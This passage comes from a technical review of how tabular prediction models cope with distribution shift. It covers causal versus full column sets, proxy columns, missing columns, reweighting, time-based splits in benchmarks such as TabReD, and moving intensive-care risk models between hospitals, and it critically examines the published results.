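| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

XGBoost gained seven points between the causal set and the full set, and nearly all of the gain came from the arguably causal columns. The remaining columns added 0.3 of a point and left the gap almost unchanged, at about −8 points. Three of the other methods did slightly better without those remaining columns. There is good evidence that a short list of columns known to be causes is too little to predict from, but much weaker evidence that a model needs columns that have no effect on the outcome.

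Nastl and Hardt found that adding anti-causal columns to the causal ones raised target accuracy in all five tasks that had them. But these columns may not be available in practice. For unemployment, they include the hours and weeks a person worked in the past year. A survey collects these together with the outcome, but an agency trying to predict unemployment would not have them yet.

Automatic methods did no better than the researchers' classification of the columns. Five training methods based on causal theory, including IRM, never beat standard models that used the arguably causal columns. Algorithms that search for causes usually found none, and one algorithm listed the number of weeks worked as a cause of unemployment.

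Some developers of causal methods have found a similar result. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) introduced a neural network that uses only direct causes. The researchers trained it on intensive-care patients aged up to 75 and tested it on older ones. A version that used every variable did better still.

### Objections to the causal test

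The main objection, raised earlier, is that the tables lack some of the direct causes the theory requires. In the two intensive-care tasks, the causal set had five of the 7,491 columns. The failure of such a short list doesn't refute the theory, and Nastl and Hardt don't claim it does. They conclude that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods work.

The shifts may also have been too mild for causal columns to help. Causal predictors are meant to limit the worst loss when the columns can change by any amount. If the change is small, discarding useful columns hurts accuracy more than it helps. In the study's simulations, causal columns gave the best target accuracy only under strong shifts.

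Mistakes in classifying the columns seem less important. Nastl and Hardt removed each causal column in turn and tried 500 random sets of columns on each of 14 tasks. The only sets that significantly beat the full table were on ASSISTments, the online tutoring task, and they all left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favour causal selection. One guess is that the target schools practised skills that were rare in the source.

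The comparison may have slightly favoured the full table, because the researchers added TableShift's best published results to their own. Those results came from models that used all the columns and had twice as many tuning trials. This could matter where the margin is a fraction of a point, but could hardly matter where it is seven points.

Accuracy benchmarks would also miss some errors. Nastl and Hardt discuss records of pneumonia patients from 78 US hospitals, in which patients with asthma were less likely to die than the others. Hospitals routinely sent the asthma patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. A model trained on these records to decide who can safely stay at home could treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The error would not show up in a test on other hospital patients, who receive the same treatment, so knowing why the correlation exists is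 more useful here than knowing how accurately it predicts.

### Why columns that cause nothing can help

Nastl and Hardt suggest that using every column makes sense under pure X-shift, because the best prediction for each row is then the same everywhere and one should build the best possible model. But Y|X-shift accounts for most of the large losses between states.

Reddy and colleagues offer an explanation that allows for Y|X-shift, which they attribute to hidden confounding, where an unrecorded variable that affects both the columns and the outcome becomes more or less common. A column that has no effect on the outcome can still help if it is a proxy for this variable, because it gives the model some of the missing information.

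For example, patients with the same row as the diabetic patient in the introduction have a 0.8 chance of returning to hospital without help at home and a 0.3 chance with it. Of these patients, 80% in the source and 20% in the target have no help. Suppose the hospital also records whether it has a relative's phone number, which it has for 90% of patients with help at home and 10% of those without. The phone number has no effect on health. The table shows the accuracy of the source's best rule with each set of columns.

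| Columns | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 70% | 40% |
| Original row and phone number | 72% | 68% |
| Original row and help at home | 78% | 72% |

Adding a column for whether a phone number is on file recovers most of the accuracy lost in the target, although it adds only two points in the source. Among patients with a number on file, the probability of a return is 0.45 in the source and 0.31 in the target; among the others, it is 0.79 and 0.65. Some Y|X-shift therefore remains, but the difference between the hospitals falls from 30 points to 14. A strict causal selection would discard this column. That would be justified if the target hospital never recorded phone numbers, since the model would then predict a return for everyone and be right only 40% of the time.

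More generally, let E be the domain, Y the outcome and X the columns, and let I(Y; X) be how much X reveals about Y, in bits. Then:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; X | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)

The first term on the right is how much information the columns give about the outcome within each domain. The second is how much the domain gives on its own. The third is how much the domain adds once the columns are known, and it measures Y|X-shift. A good proxy can raise the first term and lower the third.

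Reddy and colleagues then argue that under hidden confounding the second and third terms cancel, so that only relationships within domains matter. This step does not hold in general. Their derivation assumes that I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | X) and that I(X; E | Y) ≥ I(X; E). But I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X) always equals I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y), so both assumptions can be true only if both differences are zero.

The case for proxies doesn't depend on this argument. In simulations where the researchers knew the hidden variable, adding columns that it affected reduced prediction error. The evidence from real tables is less direct. Most of the researchers' estimates of Y|X-shift on TableShift are larger than one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, so those estimates must be wrong.

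### When columns disappear

A model that uses more columns is more vulnerable if the target data lacks some of them. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 12 datasets after removing columns from the test data. They filled each missing column with its average in the training data, or with its most common value if the column was categorical.

The table shows results for six of the models on the four datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. It gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

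| Model | Change with 40% of columns missing | Rank with all columns | Rank with 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −10.5% | 2 | 4 |
| LightGBM | −19.2% | 5 | 21 |
| XGBoost | −21.8% | 3 | 23 |
| ModernNCA (neural network) | −27.1% | 1 | 24 |
| Plain network | −6.2% | 13 | 7 |
| NODE (neural network) | −3.1% | 22 | 20 |

Boosted trees lost more accuracy than most neural networks. NODE lost little, mainly because its accuracy was already low. On the regression tasks, CatBoost's error nearly doubled when 60% of the columns were missing, the largest increase of any model, but it still ranked first. Two language models adapted for tables had the best average ranks, but they could run only on the classification tasks.

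Losses were larger when the missing columns had stronger correlations with the outcome, which is a reason to check which important columns a new site records before moving a model there. The filling method may have worsened the trees' results, because it bypasses the default branches that XGBoost uses for missing values, though those branches help only if similar values were also missing in training. The datasets also don't involve moves between states or hospitals, and one of them has only 150 rows.

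### Reweighting and collecting new rows

When the columns are adequate but the source has the wrong mix of people, researchers can give more weight to the rows that resemble the target or collect more of them. Cai and colleagues tried both on models that predict employment in the general population.

In one experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25. The model was 66% accurate on the general population, and DISDE attributed most of the drop in performance to people who were rare or absent in the source. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the other experiment, the training data included people over 25 but had too many young people. DISDE attributed more of the drop than before to people who were present in the source but hard for the model to predict, which suggested that reweighting might be enough. Reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

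Reweighting weights each source row by how common its kind is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. Suppose people up to 25 make up 80% of the source and 40% of the target. Each of them gets a weight of 0.5, and everyone older gets a weight of 3. With 1,000 source rows, the 200 older people count as 600. An average over this sample is only about as precise as one over 500 equally weighted rows, because those 200 people have 60% of the total weight. If the source had no one over 25, there would be no older people to reweight, and the only option would be to collect new data.

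The difference between 80% with reweighting and 73% with new data presumably comes from the training data or the settings, and does not show that reweighting works better. Both models were for the same population, and there is no reason why reweighted rows should be better than rows from everyone. The researchers also created both shifts by selecting on age, so they knew that reweighting by age was suitable.

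Natural shifts between states are harder to correct in this way. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tests methods that use some states' ACS income data to estimate a quantity for another state. This differs from predicting each person's income, but it depends on the same weights. Confidence intervals from methods that only reweight the data contained the true value too rarely. The paper's new estimators did much better, though their intervals were still too narrow for several states, including California and New York.

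### Finding where outcomes differ

Under Y|X-shift, the user needs labelled target rows, which can be expensive. Liu and colleagues developed an algorithm to find the part of the table where they would be most useful:

1. Train a domain classifier on source and target rows, and use it to weight both towards the people they have in common, as in DISDE.
2. Fit one model to the weighted source rows and another to the weighted target rows.
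3. For each row, calculate the difference between the two models' predictions.
4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts this difference from the columns, and report the leaves where it exceeds a chosen threshold.

Without the weighting in the first step, the two models could disagree simply because one had seen few people of a certain kind. The decision tree makes the result readable. For California and Puerto Rico, it picked out women aged 31 or over with a college education who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in certain professional jobs. This finding led the researchers to consider English proficiency.

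They then added 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows to the 20,000 from California, drawn either at random or only from the region the algorithm had found. They did this with logistic regression, a plain neural network, random forests, LightGBM and XGBoost, and report that rows from the region improved target accuracy more than random rows did. One likely reason is that a random sample contains few rows from the region. If the region held 5% of workers, 250 random rows would include only about 12 of them, too few to change what a model had learned from thousands of Californians.

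However, the algorithm used 4,000 labelled rows from Puerto Rico to find the region. Anyone who had those rows could train on them and would have little need for another 250. The test shows that some target rows are more useful than others, but not that a user could identify them without a large labelled sample. A practical version would have to find the region from a small first sample, or from an earlier move to a similar place. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses the same move to Puerto Rico to study how to collect labels efficiently, for example after a natural disaster.

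### Adapting with 32 labelled rows

Zeng and colleagues studied what can be done with very few target labels. They wrote each census row as text, with sentences such as "The age is 40", and passed it to a language model that turns text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for some of what the table leaves out. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source rows, then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 32 labelled rows from the target.

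The test covered all 7,650 pairs of states across the three ACS tasks. The score was macro F1, which measures how well a model identifies the "yes" cases and the "no" cases separately, then averages the two results. Unlike accuracy, it penalises a model that gives everyone the same answer.

On the public insurance task, fine-tuning raised the score by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest Y|X-shift, so the other 2,050 pairs gained about 0.2 points on average. On those 500 pairs, the fine-tuned network also beat XGBoost by 2.2 points. A few labels therefore seem to help substantially after a large Y|X-shift and very little otherwise, but a user with only a few labels may not know whether the shift is large.

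The paper's most prominent measure is FractionBest, the share of pairs on which a given method is best, counted only among pairs where the best method beats the second best by more than one point. The table compares the network that uses embeddings with methods that use the ordinary columns.

| Task | FractionBest without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Mobility | 78% | 86% |
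| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

FractionBest can exaggerate the advantage of a method that is unlike the others. Suppose the embedding network wins by two points on 30 of 100 pairs of states. On the other 70, XGBoost and LightGBM both beat it by about two points but are within half a point of each other. Those 70 pairs don't count because no single method is clearly ahead, so the network's FractionBest is 100%. The study includes three similar versions of boosted trees, so this could well have happened often, which makes the average scores a safer guide.

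Zeng and colleagues used target labels even in the versions without fine-tuning. They chose every method's settings using 32 labelled target rows, and fine-tuning used another 32. In a fairer comparison, they gave both versions 64 labels. For mobility and public insurance, fine-tuning on half of these labels was clearly better than using all of them to choose settings, but for income it was only marginally better.

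The 32 rows for choosing settings were also balanced, with 16 "yes" and 16 "no" cases. In Puerto Rico, where 11% of workers have a high income, one would have to label about 145 randomly chosen workers to find 16 with a high income. And 32 rows give only a rough idea of which settings are best, because an accuracy of 80% measured on that many rows has a standard error of about seven points.

The comparison with boosted trees is also weak because the trees were trained without the embeddings, since trees are slow to train on thousands of columns, and apparently without any target rows. Part of the network's advantage could therefore come from the 32 extra target rows, which might have helped XGBoost too.

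Adding Wikipedia text about each state's economy helped on some tasks and hurt on others. This is not surprising, because each network had trained on a single state. Every training row had the same text, so the network could not learn how different text should change its predictions.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) fine-tunes TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, on the ACS income task and tests it on three shifts between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Ordinary fine-tuning gives an accuracy of 78.1% on average and 64.3% in the worst-off group. A robust version, which forms groups by clustering similar rows, reaches 78.5% on average and 68.3% in the worst-off group. This is a better result for a robust objective than most of those on TableShift and WhyShift, but nearly all of the improvement is in the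 worst-off group, and the test covers only three pairs of states.

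## Training on earlier years and testing on later ones

People train a model on past records and use it on future ones, so nearly every user faces some shift over time, even without moving the model to another state. Benchmarks of tabular data have mostly ignored this. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found 53 that might drift because their records accumulated over time. Only 15 came with the dates needed to test for drift. Eight of these are from TableShift, which doesn't split any of its datasets by date.

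### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Suppose a food delivery firm wants to predict which orders will arrive late. Half of all months have roadworks. In those months 80% of orders are late, and in other months 20% are. The firm's table doesn't record roadworks, but it has a column for the price of fuel, which is different every month.

If the firm sets aside random rows for testing, each test order shares its month and fuel price with orders in the training set. The model can learn which prices went with late orders, and it will be right 80% of the time. Next month the fuel price is new and doesn't indicate whether there are roadworks. If the model then predicts the same outcome for every order, "late" or "on time", it will be right about either 80% or 20% of them. Over many future months, its accuracy will average 50%.

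Temporal leakage occurs when a model trains on information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction. To avoid it, researchers sort the rows by date, train on those before a cut-off and test on those after it. They also have to remove any column whose value nobody would have known when the prediction was made.

### TabReD's eight datasets

TabReD is a collection of eight datasets with time splits. Four come from Kaggle competitions and four from production systems at a large technology company. Three of the datasets cover insurance sales, loan defaults and house prices. The tables have a median of 261 columns, many more than the census tables.

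The table below gives results for XGBoost, the neural network MLP-PLR and the retrieval method TabR. MLP-PLR is a plain network that first turns each number into several wave-like features. TabR looks up similar training rows and uses their outcomes to make its prediction. The first three scores are AUCs, where higher is better. The rest are root-mean-square errors, where lower is better.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows used | Columns | XGBoost | MLP-PLR | TabR |
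|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesite Insurance | Customer accepts an insurance plan | 224,000 | 296 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.949 |
| Ecom Offers | Customer redeems a discount offer | 106,000 | 119 | 0.576 | 0.596 | 0.594 |
| HomeCredit Default | Borrower defaults on a loan | 381,000 | 696 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| Sberbank Housing | Price of a home | 20,000 | 387 | 0.242 | 0.244 | 0.282 |
| Cooking Time | Time a restaurant needs for an order | 228,000 | 195 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.483 |
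| Delivery ETA | Arrival time of a grocery courier | 224,000 | 225 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.551 |
| Maps Routing | Length of a car journey | 192,000 | 1,026 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.164 |
| Weather | Temperature | 605,000 | 98 | 1.467 | 1.518 | 1.467 |

Boosted trees and MLP-PLR perform similarly. Averaged over the eight datasets, XGBoost ranks 2.9, LightGBM 3.1, CatBoost 3.4 and MLP-PLR 3.8. An ensemble of MLP-PLR networks ranks best, at 2.4. The retrieval methods ModernNCA (5.6) and TabR (6.0) rank below a plain network (5.0), even though both had beaten boosted trees on earlier benchmarks with random splits.

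Rubachev and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. The rows that a retrieval method looks up may be out of date, or the many noisy and overlapping columns may lead it to the wrong rows. Their experiment on the same datasets partly separates these explanations. They took three time windows from each dataset and compared a time split of each window with a random split of the same size. On the random splits, TabR beat the plain network on Cooking Time and Homesite Insurance, and beat XGBoost on Weather. Both kinds of split used the same columns, so time must explain at least some of the difference.

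XGBoost's lead over the networks also shrank on six of the eight datasets when the test rows came from later dates. Rubachev and colleagues think trees may have exploited leakage in the random splits. This is plausible because a tree can isolate one month's fuel price with two thresholds on one column. Trees were still among the best methods on the time splits, so they remain worth considering, though with a smaller expected advantage.

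TabReD provides little evidence about medicine or social surveys, as its creators acknowledge. It also doesn't measure how much of a loss in performance comes from Y|X-shift.

### Choosing the training and validation periods

Most methods need a third set of rows, the validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues took their validation rows from the last period before the cut-off. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that this choice lowers accuracy.

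One problem is training lag. The newest rows are most like future data, but the model never trains on them because they are in the validation set. Cai and Ye kept the validation and test rows fixed and moved the training rows closer to the cut-off. Scores improved by an average of 1.62% across three networks, and by 2.19% for ModernNCA, which retrieves neighbours from the training rows.

The other problem is validation bias. The time gap between the training and validation rows is shorter than the gap between the training and test rows, so the test rows have drifted further. Settings that look best on the validation rows may therefore fit the training period too closely. Making the two gaps more similar improved scores by 0.59%.

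Cai and Ye's solution is to validate on the oldest rows and train on all later rows up to the cut-off. This works if the data drift at a steady rate, because rows from two months before the training period then differ from it about as much as rows from two months after. Validating on earlier rows reduced performance by 0.91%, which is less than the gain from training on more recent rows.

The table shows the three protocols for an invented dataset that covers one year. The test rows always come from November and December, so choosing validation rows at random doesn't leak anything from the test period. The last two columns compare each protocol with TabReD's, averaged over 11 methods.

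| Protocol | Training rows | Validation rows | Change in score | Change in spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabReD | January to August | September and October | – | – |
| Random | Most rows from January to October | The other rows from January to October | +2.17% | +154% |
| Cai and Ye | March to October | January and February | +2.18% | +17% |

The new protocol matches the random one on average and is much more stable. TabM, an efficient ensemble of networks, comes first with random validation rows but third under the new protocol, where its average rank is 4.0, behind CatBoost at 2.1 and XGBoost at 3.4. Part of the apparent difference between methods therefore comes from how well a given validation set suits them.

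The average gain seems to come from large improvements on a few datasets, with very little change on most. Cai and Ye's later paper, described below, lists scores under the new protocol that can be compared with TabReD's. CatBoost's AUC on Ecom Offers rises from 0.560 to 0.624, and its error on Sberbank Housing falls by 8%. On the other six datasets its scores change by less than 1%, and XGBoost shows the same pattern. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have prepared the columns differently.

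The main comparison leaves out a simpler way to remove training lag, which is to choose settings on a late validation period and then retrain on all the rows up to the cut-off. This is easy with boosted trees but harder with networks that rely on validation rows to decide when to stop.

### Telling the model the date

Cai and Ye noticed that the networks' internal features had lost most of the weekly and yearly cycles visible in the raw data. They therefore gave the networks the date t as a set of waves:

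sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here T is the length of a cycle, such as a day, a week, a month or a year, and larger values of k allow more detailed patterns within it. An optional term represents the steady passage of time. Adding the waves improved a plain network by 1.31%, ModernNCA by 0.30% and MLP-PLR by 0.01%. Supplying the date as a single number, or as separate columns for year, month, day and so on, made all three slightly worse.

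A column can also change its meaning while its values stay the same. A salary that counted as high ten years ago may be ordinary now. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, have a small network adjust every column according to the date:

adjusted x = γ(t) × g(x; λ(t)) + β(t)

The function g makes the column's distribution more or less lopsided, depending on λ. Then γ stretches or compresses the values, and β moves them all up or down. If salaries rise by 3% a year, for example, the network could learn to scale them back so that a high salary has about the same value every year.

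With this adjustment, TabM has the best average rank on TabReD, 3.5 against CatBoost's 4.4. Cai and Ye believe it is the first deep method to outperform boosted trees consistently under shift over time. "Consistently" seems too strong, and it is fairer to call the two models level. TabM beats CatBoost on five datasets, ties on one and loses on two. Most of its wins are tiny, and the largest difference is a loss (an AUC of 0.846 against CatBoost's 0.862 on loan defaults). Averaging the percentage differences instead of the ranks puts CatBoost ahead by 0.1%.

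The loan data also show how easily such comparisons can change. On HomeCredit Default, a plain network has an AUC of 0.85 in TabReD but only 0.55, little better than guessing, in Cai and Ye's results. Different validation rows are unlikely to explain so large a gap, since the trees' scores hardly differ. A more likely cause is how the columns were prepared.

### Pretraining on mechanisms that change

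The developers of *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* took a different approach, which was to pretrain a tabular foundation model on simulated tables that drift. Ordinary TabPFN learns from artificial tables in which the process generating the rows never changes. The drifting tables come from a process with several steps:

1. Draw a random causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, passed through a simple function.
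2. Choose a few of the links between variables and let their weights change over time.
3. Draw a second random causal model that takes the date as its input and gives the weights of those links as its output.
4. Generate rows for a series of periods, and train the network to predict outcomes in the later periods from labelled rows in the earlier ones.

For example, the effect of age on an outcome might be 0.2 in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 0.4 in the third. A model that ignores dates would estimate about 0.3. After training on millions of such tables, the network can learn that 0.5 is a better guess for the fourth year. A changing link between a column and the outcome produces Y|X-shift, and a changing link among the causes of the columns can produce X-shift, so the network trains on both.

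The developers tested it on eight simulated and ten real datasets, with three cut-off dates for each. On the simulated ones it had an average AUC of 0.844 after the cut-off, compared with 0.749 for the best other method. The real datasets gave these averages:

| Method | AUC after the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.822 |
| Ordinary TabPFN | 0.820 |
| CatBoost | 0.796 |
| XGBoost | 0.795 |
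| LightGBM | 0.778 |

Ordinary TabPFN already had almost all of the new model's lead over boosted trees on real data, and the 0.002 difference between the two versions is well within the margin of error. The drifting tables seem to have helped more with other measures. The new model's accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 71.2% for the best other method, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Its AUC still fell from 0.887 on records from the training period to 0.822 on later ones.

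Results on simulated and real data probably differ because the simulated tables drift more strongly and in simpler ways, as when a cluster of points moves steadily in one direction. All the datasets were small, and the developers cut down some larger ones to fit, so these results provide no evidence about tables the size of TabReD's.

In a side experiment that may be more useful to people who work with tree models, the developers also trained the other methods on the most recent period alone. Compared with training on all periods without dates, this raised CatBoost's AUC from 0.613 to 0.684 on the simulated data but lowered it from 0.794 to 0.752 on the real data. Discarding old records makes sense only when outdated patterns in them make predictions worse by more than the extra rows improve them, which apparently wasn't the case in these real datasets.

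### Newer tests of foundation models

After adjusting for dataset size, *Beyond IID* found that time splits made no significant difference to how the best tabular foundation model ranked across its 142 datasets, but splits by group still did. Without that adjustment, tabular foundation models appear to do badly on time splits. However, they also do badly on large tables, and 57% of the time-split datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others.

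For large tables, one remedy is to show the foundation model only the training rows most similar to the new one. As with TabR, a similar row from years ago may carry an outdated label. *TabDivER* (2026) selects a more varied set of rows instead. On six TabReD datasets, it raised the accuracy of one version of TabPFN from 84.4% to 85.0% but lowered TabICL's from 86.0% to 85.6%. The reported AUCs, all above 0.90, are hard to reconcile with TabReD's results. Only two of the six datasets have a yes-or-no outcome, and no method in TabReD's results exceeds 0.61 on one of them, Ecom Offers. An average above 0.90 would require at least 0.80 there, even with a perfect score on the other, so the test may differ from TabReD's.

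### Do shifts over time differ in kind?

On WhyShift's public insurance task for New York, a model trained on 2010 data loses 6.4 points when tested on 2017 data. Only 13% of that loss comes from Y|X-shift, which usually accounts for the larger part of the loss between states. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because unrecorded economic conditions stay fairly constant within a state.

Other evidence is consistent with the idea that models lose less accuracy across years than across places. Ding and colleagues trained an income model on national data from 2014 and found that its accuracy fell only slightly by 2018, whereas results between states were unpredictable. They asked why results were more stable over time than between places, but left the question open. The result in *Beyond IID* on unseen groups is also consistent with this idea, though it concerns how methods rank, not how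 much accuracy they lose.

The New York result is still surprising, because the Affordable Care Act changed the rules during those years. From 2014 it let states extend Medicaid to more low-income adults, which should change the chance of coverage for people with identical features. New York already covered many such adults, which may be why the effect was small there. A state that covered fewer of them before 2014 could well show much more Y|X-shift. Some Y|X-shift could also have gone undetected, because DISDE measures only its effect on the model's errors.

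Inflation blurs the distinction further. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2010 and 2017, so by 2017 the task's $30,000 income limit was worth about $26,700 in 2010 money. If the figures aren't adjusted, a person whose real income never changed has a higher recorded income in 2017, which is X-shift. Someone whose recorded income stayed the same is poorer than before and may now qualify for help, which is Y|X-shift.

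*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), which uses the same survey, does suggest a larger role for the outcome. It compares 2014 with 2018 within states and reports a shift of about 0.1 for the outcome and less than 0.01 for every other variable. X-shift cannot easily explain a change in the outcome's frequency when the columns barely change. But the paper compares one column at a time, so it could miss a change in how columns combine.

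Sudden events are the most obvious candidates for strong Y|X-shift over time. In a recession, a borrower with the same income and debts is more likely to default. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* mentions intensive-care models that failed to adapt to COVID-19 patients, and fraudsters who change their methods in response to the models meant to catch them. In both cases, the same recorded facts may come to predict a different outcome. However, neither example shows how much accuracy was lost to each type of shift, and neither do TabReD's loan data. The evidence for a difference in kind comes mainly from one insurance task, which isn't enough to settle the question.

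### What a single cut-off can't show

Because dates have an order, a researcher can measure how quickly a dataset drifts before the cut-off and extend the trend beyond it, as *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* tries to do. States have no such order, so there is no comparable trend to extend when a model trained in Nebraska is tested in Louisiana. A time split also matches the conditions a deployed model faces more closely than most splits by state do.

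But a single cut-off tests the model on only one future period. The delivery firm in the earlier example would measure an accuracy of either 80% or 20% if it tested on a single month, although the long-run figure is 50%. *Beyond IID* reduces this problem by testing at several dates. It sets how far ahead the model has to predict, moves the cut-off back by that much each time, and stops when less than half the data would remain for training. The results are not independent, because the training sets overlap. If the records contain no recession, no choice of dates will show how the model performs in one.

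A single average over the test period also hides the timing of a loss. An average drop of four points could be a steady decline that reaches eight points by the end, or a sudden fall of eight points halfway through. Regular retraining might deal with the first, but the second requires someone to notice the change. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) tests the current model on each new row before making that row available for training, so accuracy can be plotted over time and the two cases can be distinguished. The study separates abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift, which earlier work on foundation models for such streams had not compared.

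Delays in observing labels matter a great deal in lending. The outcome in TableShift's HELOC task takes 24 months to observe, so a lender building this model in January 2026 could train only on accounts opened before January 2024. A test on accounts opened immediately after the training period would leave out those two years of drift.

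## Moving models between hospitals

Neither TableShift nor WhyShift includes a task that trains a model on one hospital's data and tests it on another's. Gardner and colleagues split TableShift's clinical tasks by other attributes, such as insurance or route of admission, and the original WhyShift has no medical data. The evidence on hospitals therefore comes from medical research, much of it on intensive care, where several hospitals have made their records public.

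These studies usually report AUC. Some also report the calibration slope, which researchers get by regressing outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

### From one hospital to another

The eICU database covers about 200,000 intensive-care stays in 208 US hospitals. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, then tested each model at the other nine. The median AUC in the test hospital was 0.801, and the median change from the training hospital was −0.018. AUC fell by 0.065 or more in a quarter of the comparisons and rose by 0.032 or more in another quarter.

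Some of that spread is noise. Each AUC for a training hospital came from about 163 patients, of whom perhaps ten died, so it could easily be off by 0.05.

Calibration was also imperfect, with a median slope of 0.85 in the test hospital. When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the median slope was 0.97 and AUC hardly changed. But the regional models were trained on 5,000 stays, compared with 1,631 for the hospital models. Small training sets themselves produce slopes below 1, so the improvement may come from training on more stays rather than from mixing hospitals.

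Boosted trees lost more performance in a Dutch study. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) used XGBoost to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. Its data covered 44,837 patients from a university hospital (Amsterdam UMC) and two large teaching hospitals (OLVG and Maasstad). The table gives the AUC of each model in each hospital.

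| Training data | Tested at Maasstad | Tested at OLVG | Tested at Amsterdam UMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.765 |
| Maasstad | – | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| OLVG | 0.705 | – | 0.705 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.692 | 0.710 | – |
| Maasstad and OLVG | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.711 |

Training on two hospitals gave a slightly better result in Amsterdam than training on either alone, but a local model was still much better.

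Much of the OLVG model's loss in Amsterdam comes from how it ranks heart-surgery patients against everyone else. Its AUC there was 0.060 lower than the local model's overall, but only 0.018 lower among heart-surgery patients and 0.021 lower among the others. The overall gap can be larger because AUC also compares patients across the two groups. In Amsterdam, 2.2% of heart-surgery patients and 9.2% of the others returned or died, so a good model should rank most heart-surgery patients below most of the others. The OLVG model hardly separated the groups, predicting average risks of 8.5% and 11.3%.

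OLVG also performs heart surgery, and the model was accurate for its own heart-surgery patients, predicting 4.7% when the true figure was 4.3%. The Amsterdam patients had higher predicted risk but better outcomes. Either similar rows carry a different risk in Amsterdam, which is Y|X-shift, or many of these patients had rows that were rare at OLVG. Scaling all the predictions by one factor wouldn't fix this, because the model overestimated risk nearly fourfold in one group and by about a quarter in the other.

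### Simple models against boosted trees

Tree-based models look less dominant in transfers between hospitals than on TableShift. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) moved six kinds of model in both directions between a university hospital in Dresden and MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital. The models used 28 routine measurements to predict death in intensive care, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 72 hours. Models trained at the hospital where they were tested generally did best. Among the transferred models, logistic regression, a decision tree and two additive models kept their performance significantly better than XGBoost and a neural network did.

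The researchers suggest that flexible models learn patterns specific to one hospital. This fits the regression experiments of Dimitriadis and colleagues, in which an additive model usually lost less performance than LightGBM. But the researchers studied only two hospitals. Their significance tests also treat 25 evaluations of each model as independent, though the evaluations share many patients.

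In another transfer from MIMIC-IV, trees did better than a linear model. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* tests models that predict whether circulation will soon stabilise in patients with septic shock who have just started vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In eICU, its boosted trees had an AUC of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 1.08. A penalised linear model had an AUC of 0.70 and a slope of only 0.33. The confidence intervals for the two AUCs overlap widely, so the difference in calibration is more striking.

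### A robust objective for boosted trees

Neither of the 2023 suites tested DRO on boosted trees. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, ran a closely related test on nine databases with 400,000 patients from the United States, Europe and China. Their method, anchor boosting, changes the loss that LightGBM minimises. For a numerical outcome, the new loss is, up to a constant factor:

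Σ over databases [ sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)² ]

Here n is the number of rows from a database, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1 this is ordinary boosting. A larger γ adds to the loss when predictions for any one database are too high or too low on average. For example, if they are 0.2 too low on average over 1,000 rows, γ = 6 adds 5 × 1,000 × 0.04 = 200 to the loss. For linear models, the penalty has been proven to protect against larger shifts of the same kind as those between the training databases, but there is no such guarantee for trees.

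The researchers trained on six databases, leaving one out when it was the test target. They used three others only for testing because these differed most: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. When they predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead, the penalty cut the squared error by about 1% on four of the nine targets and by 3% at the children's hospital.

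These gains are small, but they are evidence for a robust objective because the comparison changes only γ. They are somewhat optimistic because they show what a good choice of γ could achieve. A user without target data has to choose γ by leaving out one training database at a time, and this typically led to values between 1 and 4, which the researchers consider too small for the three most unusual databases.

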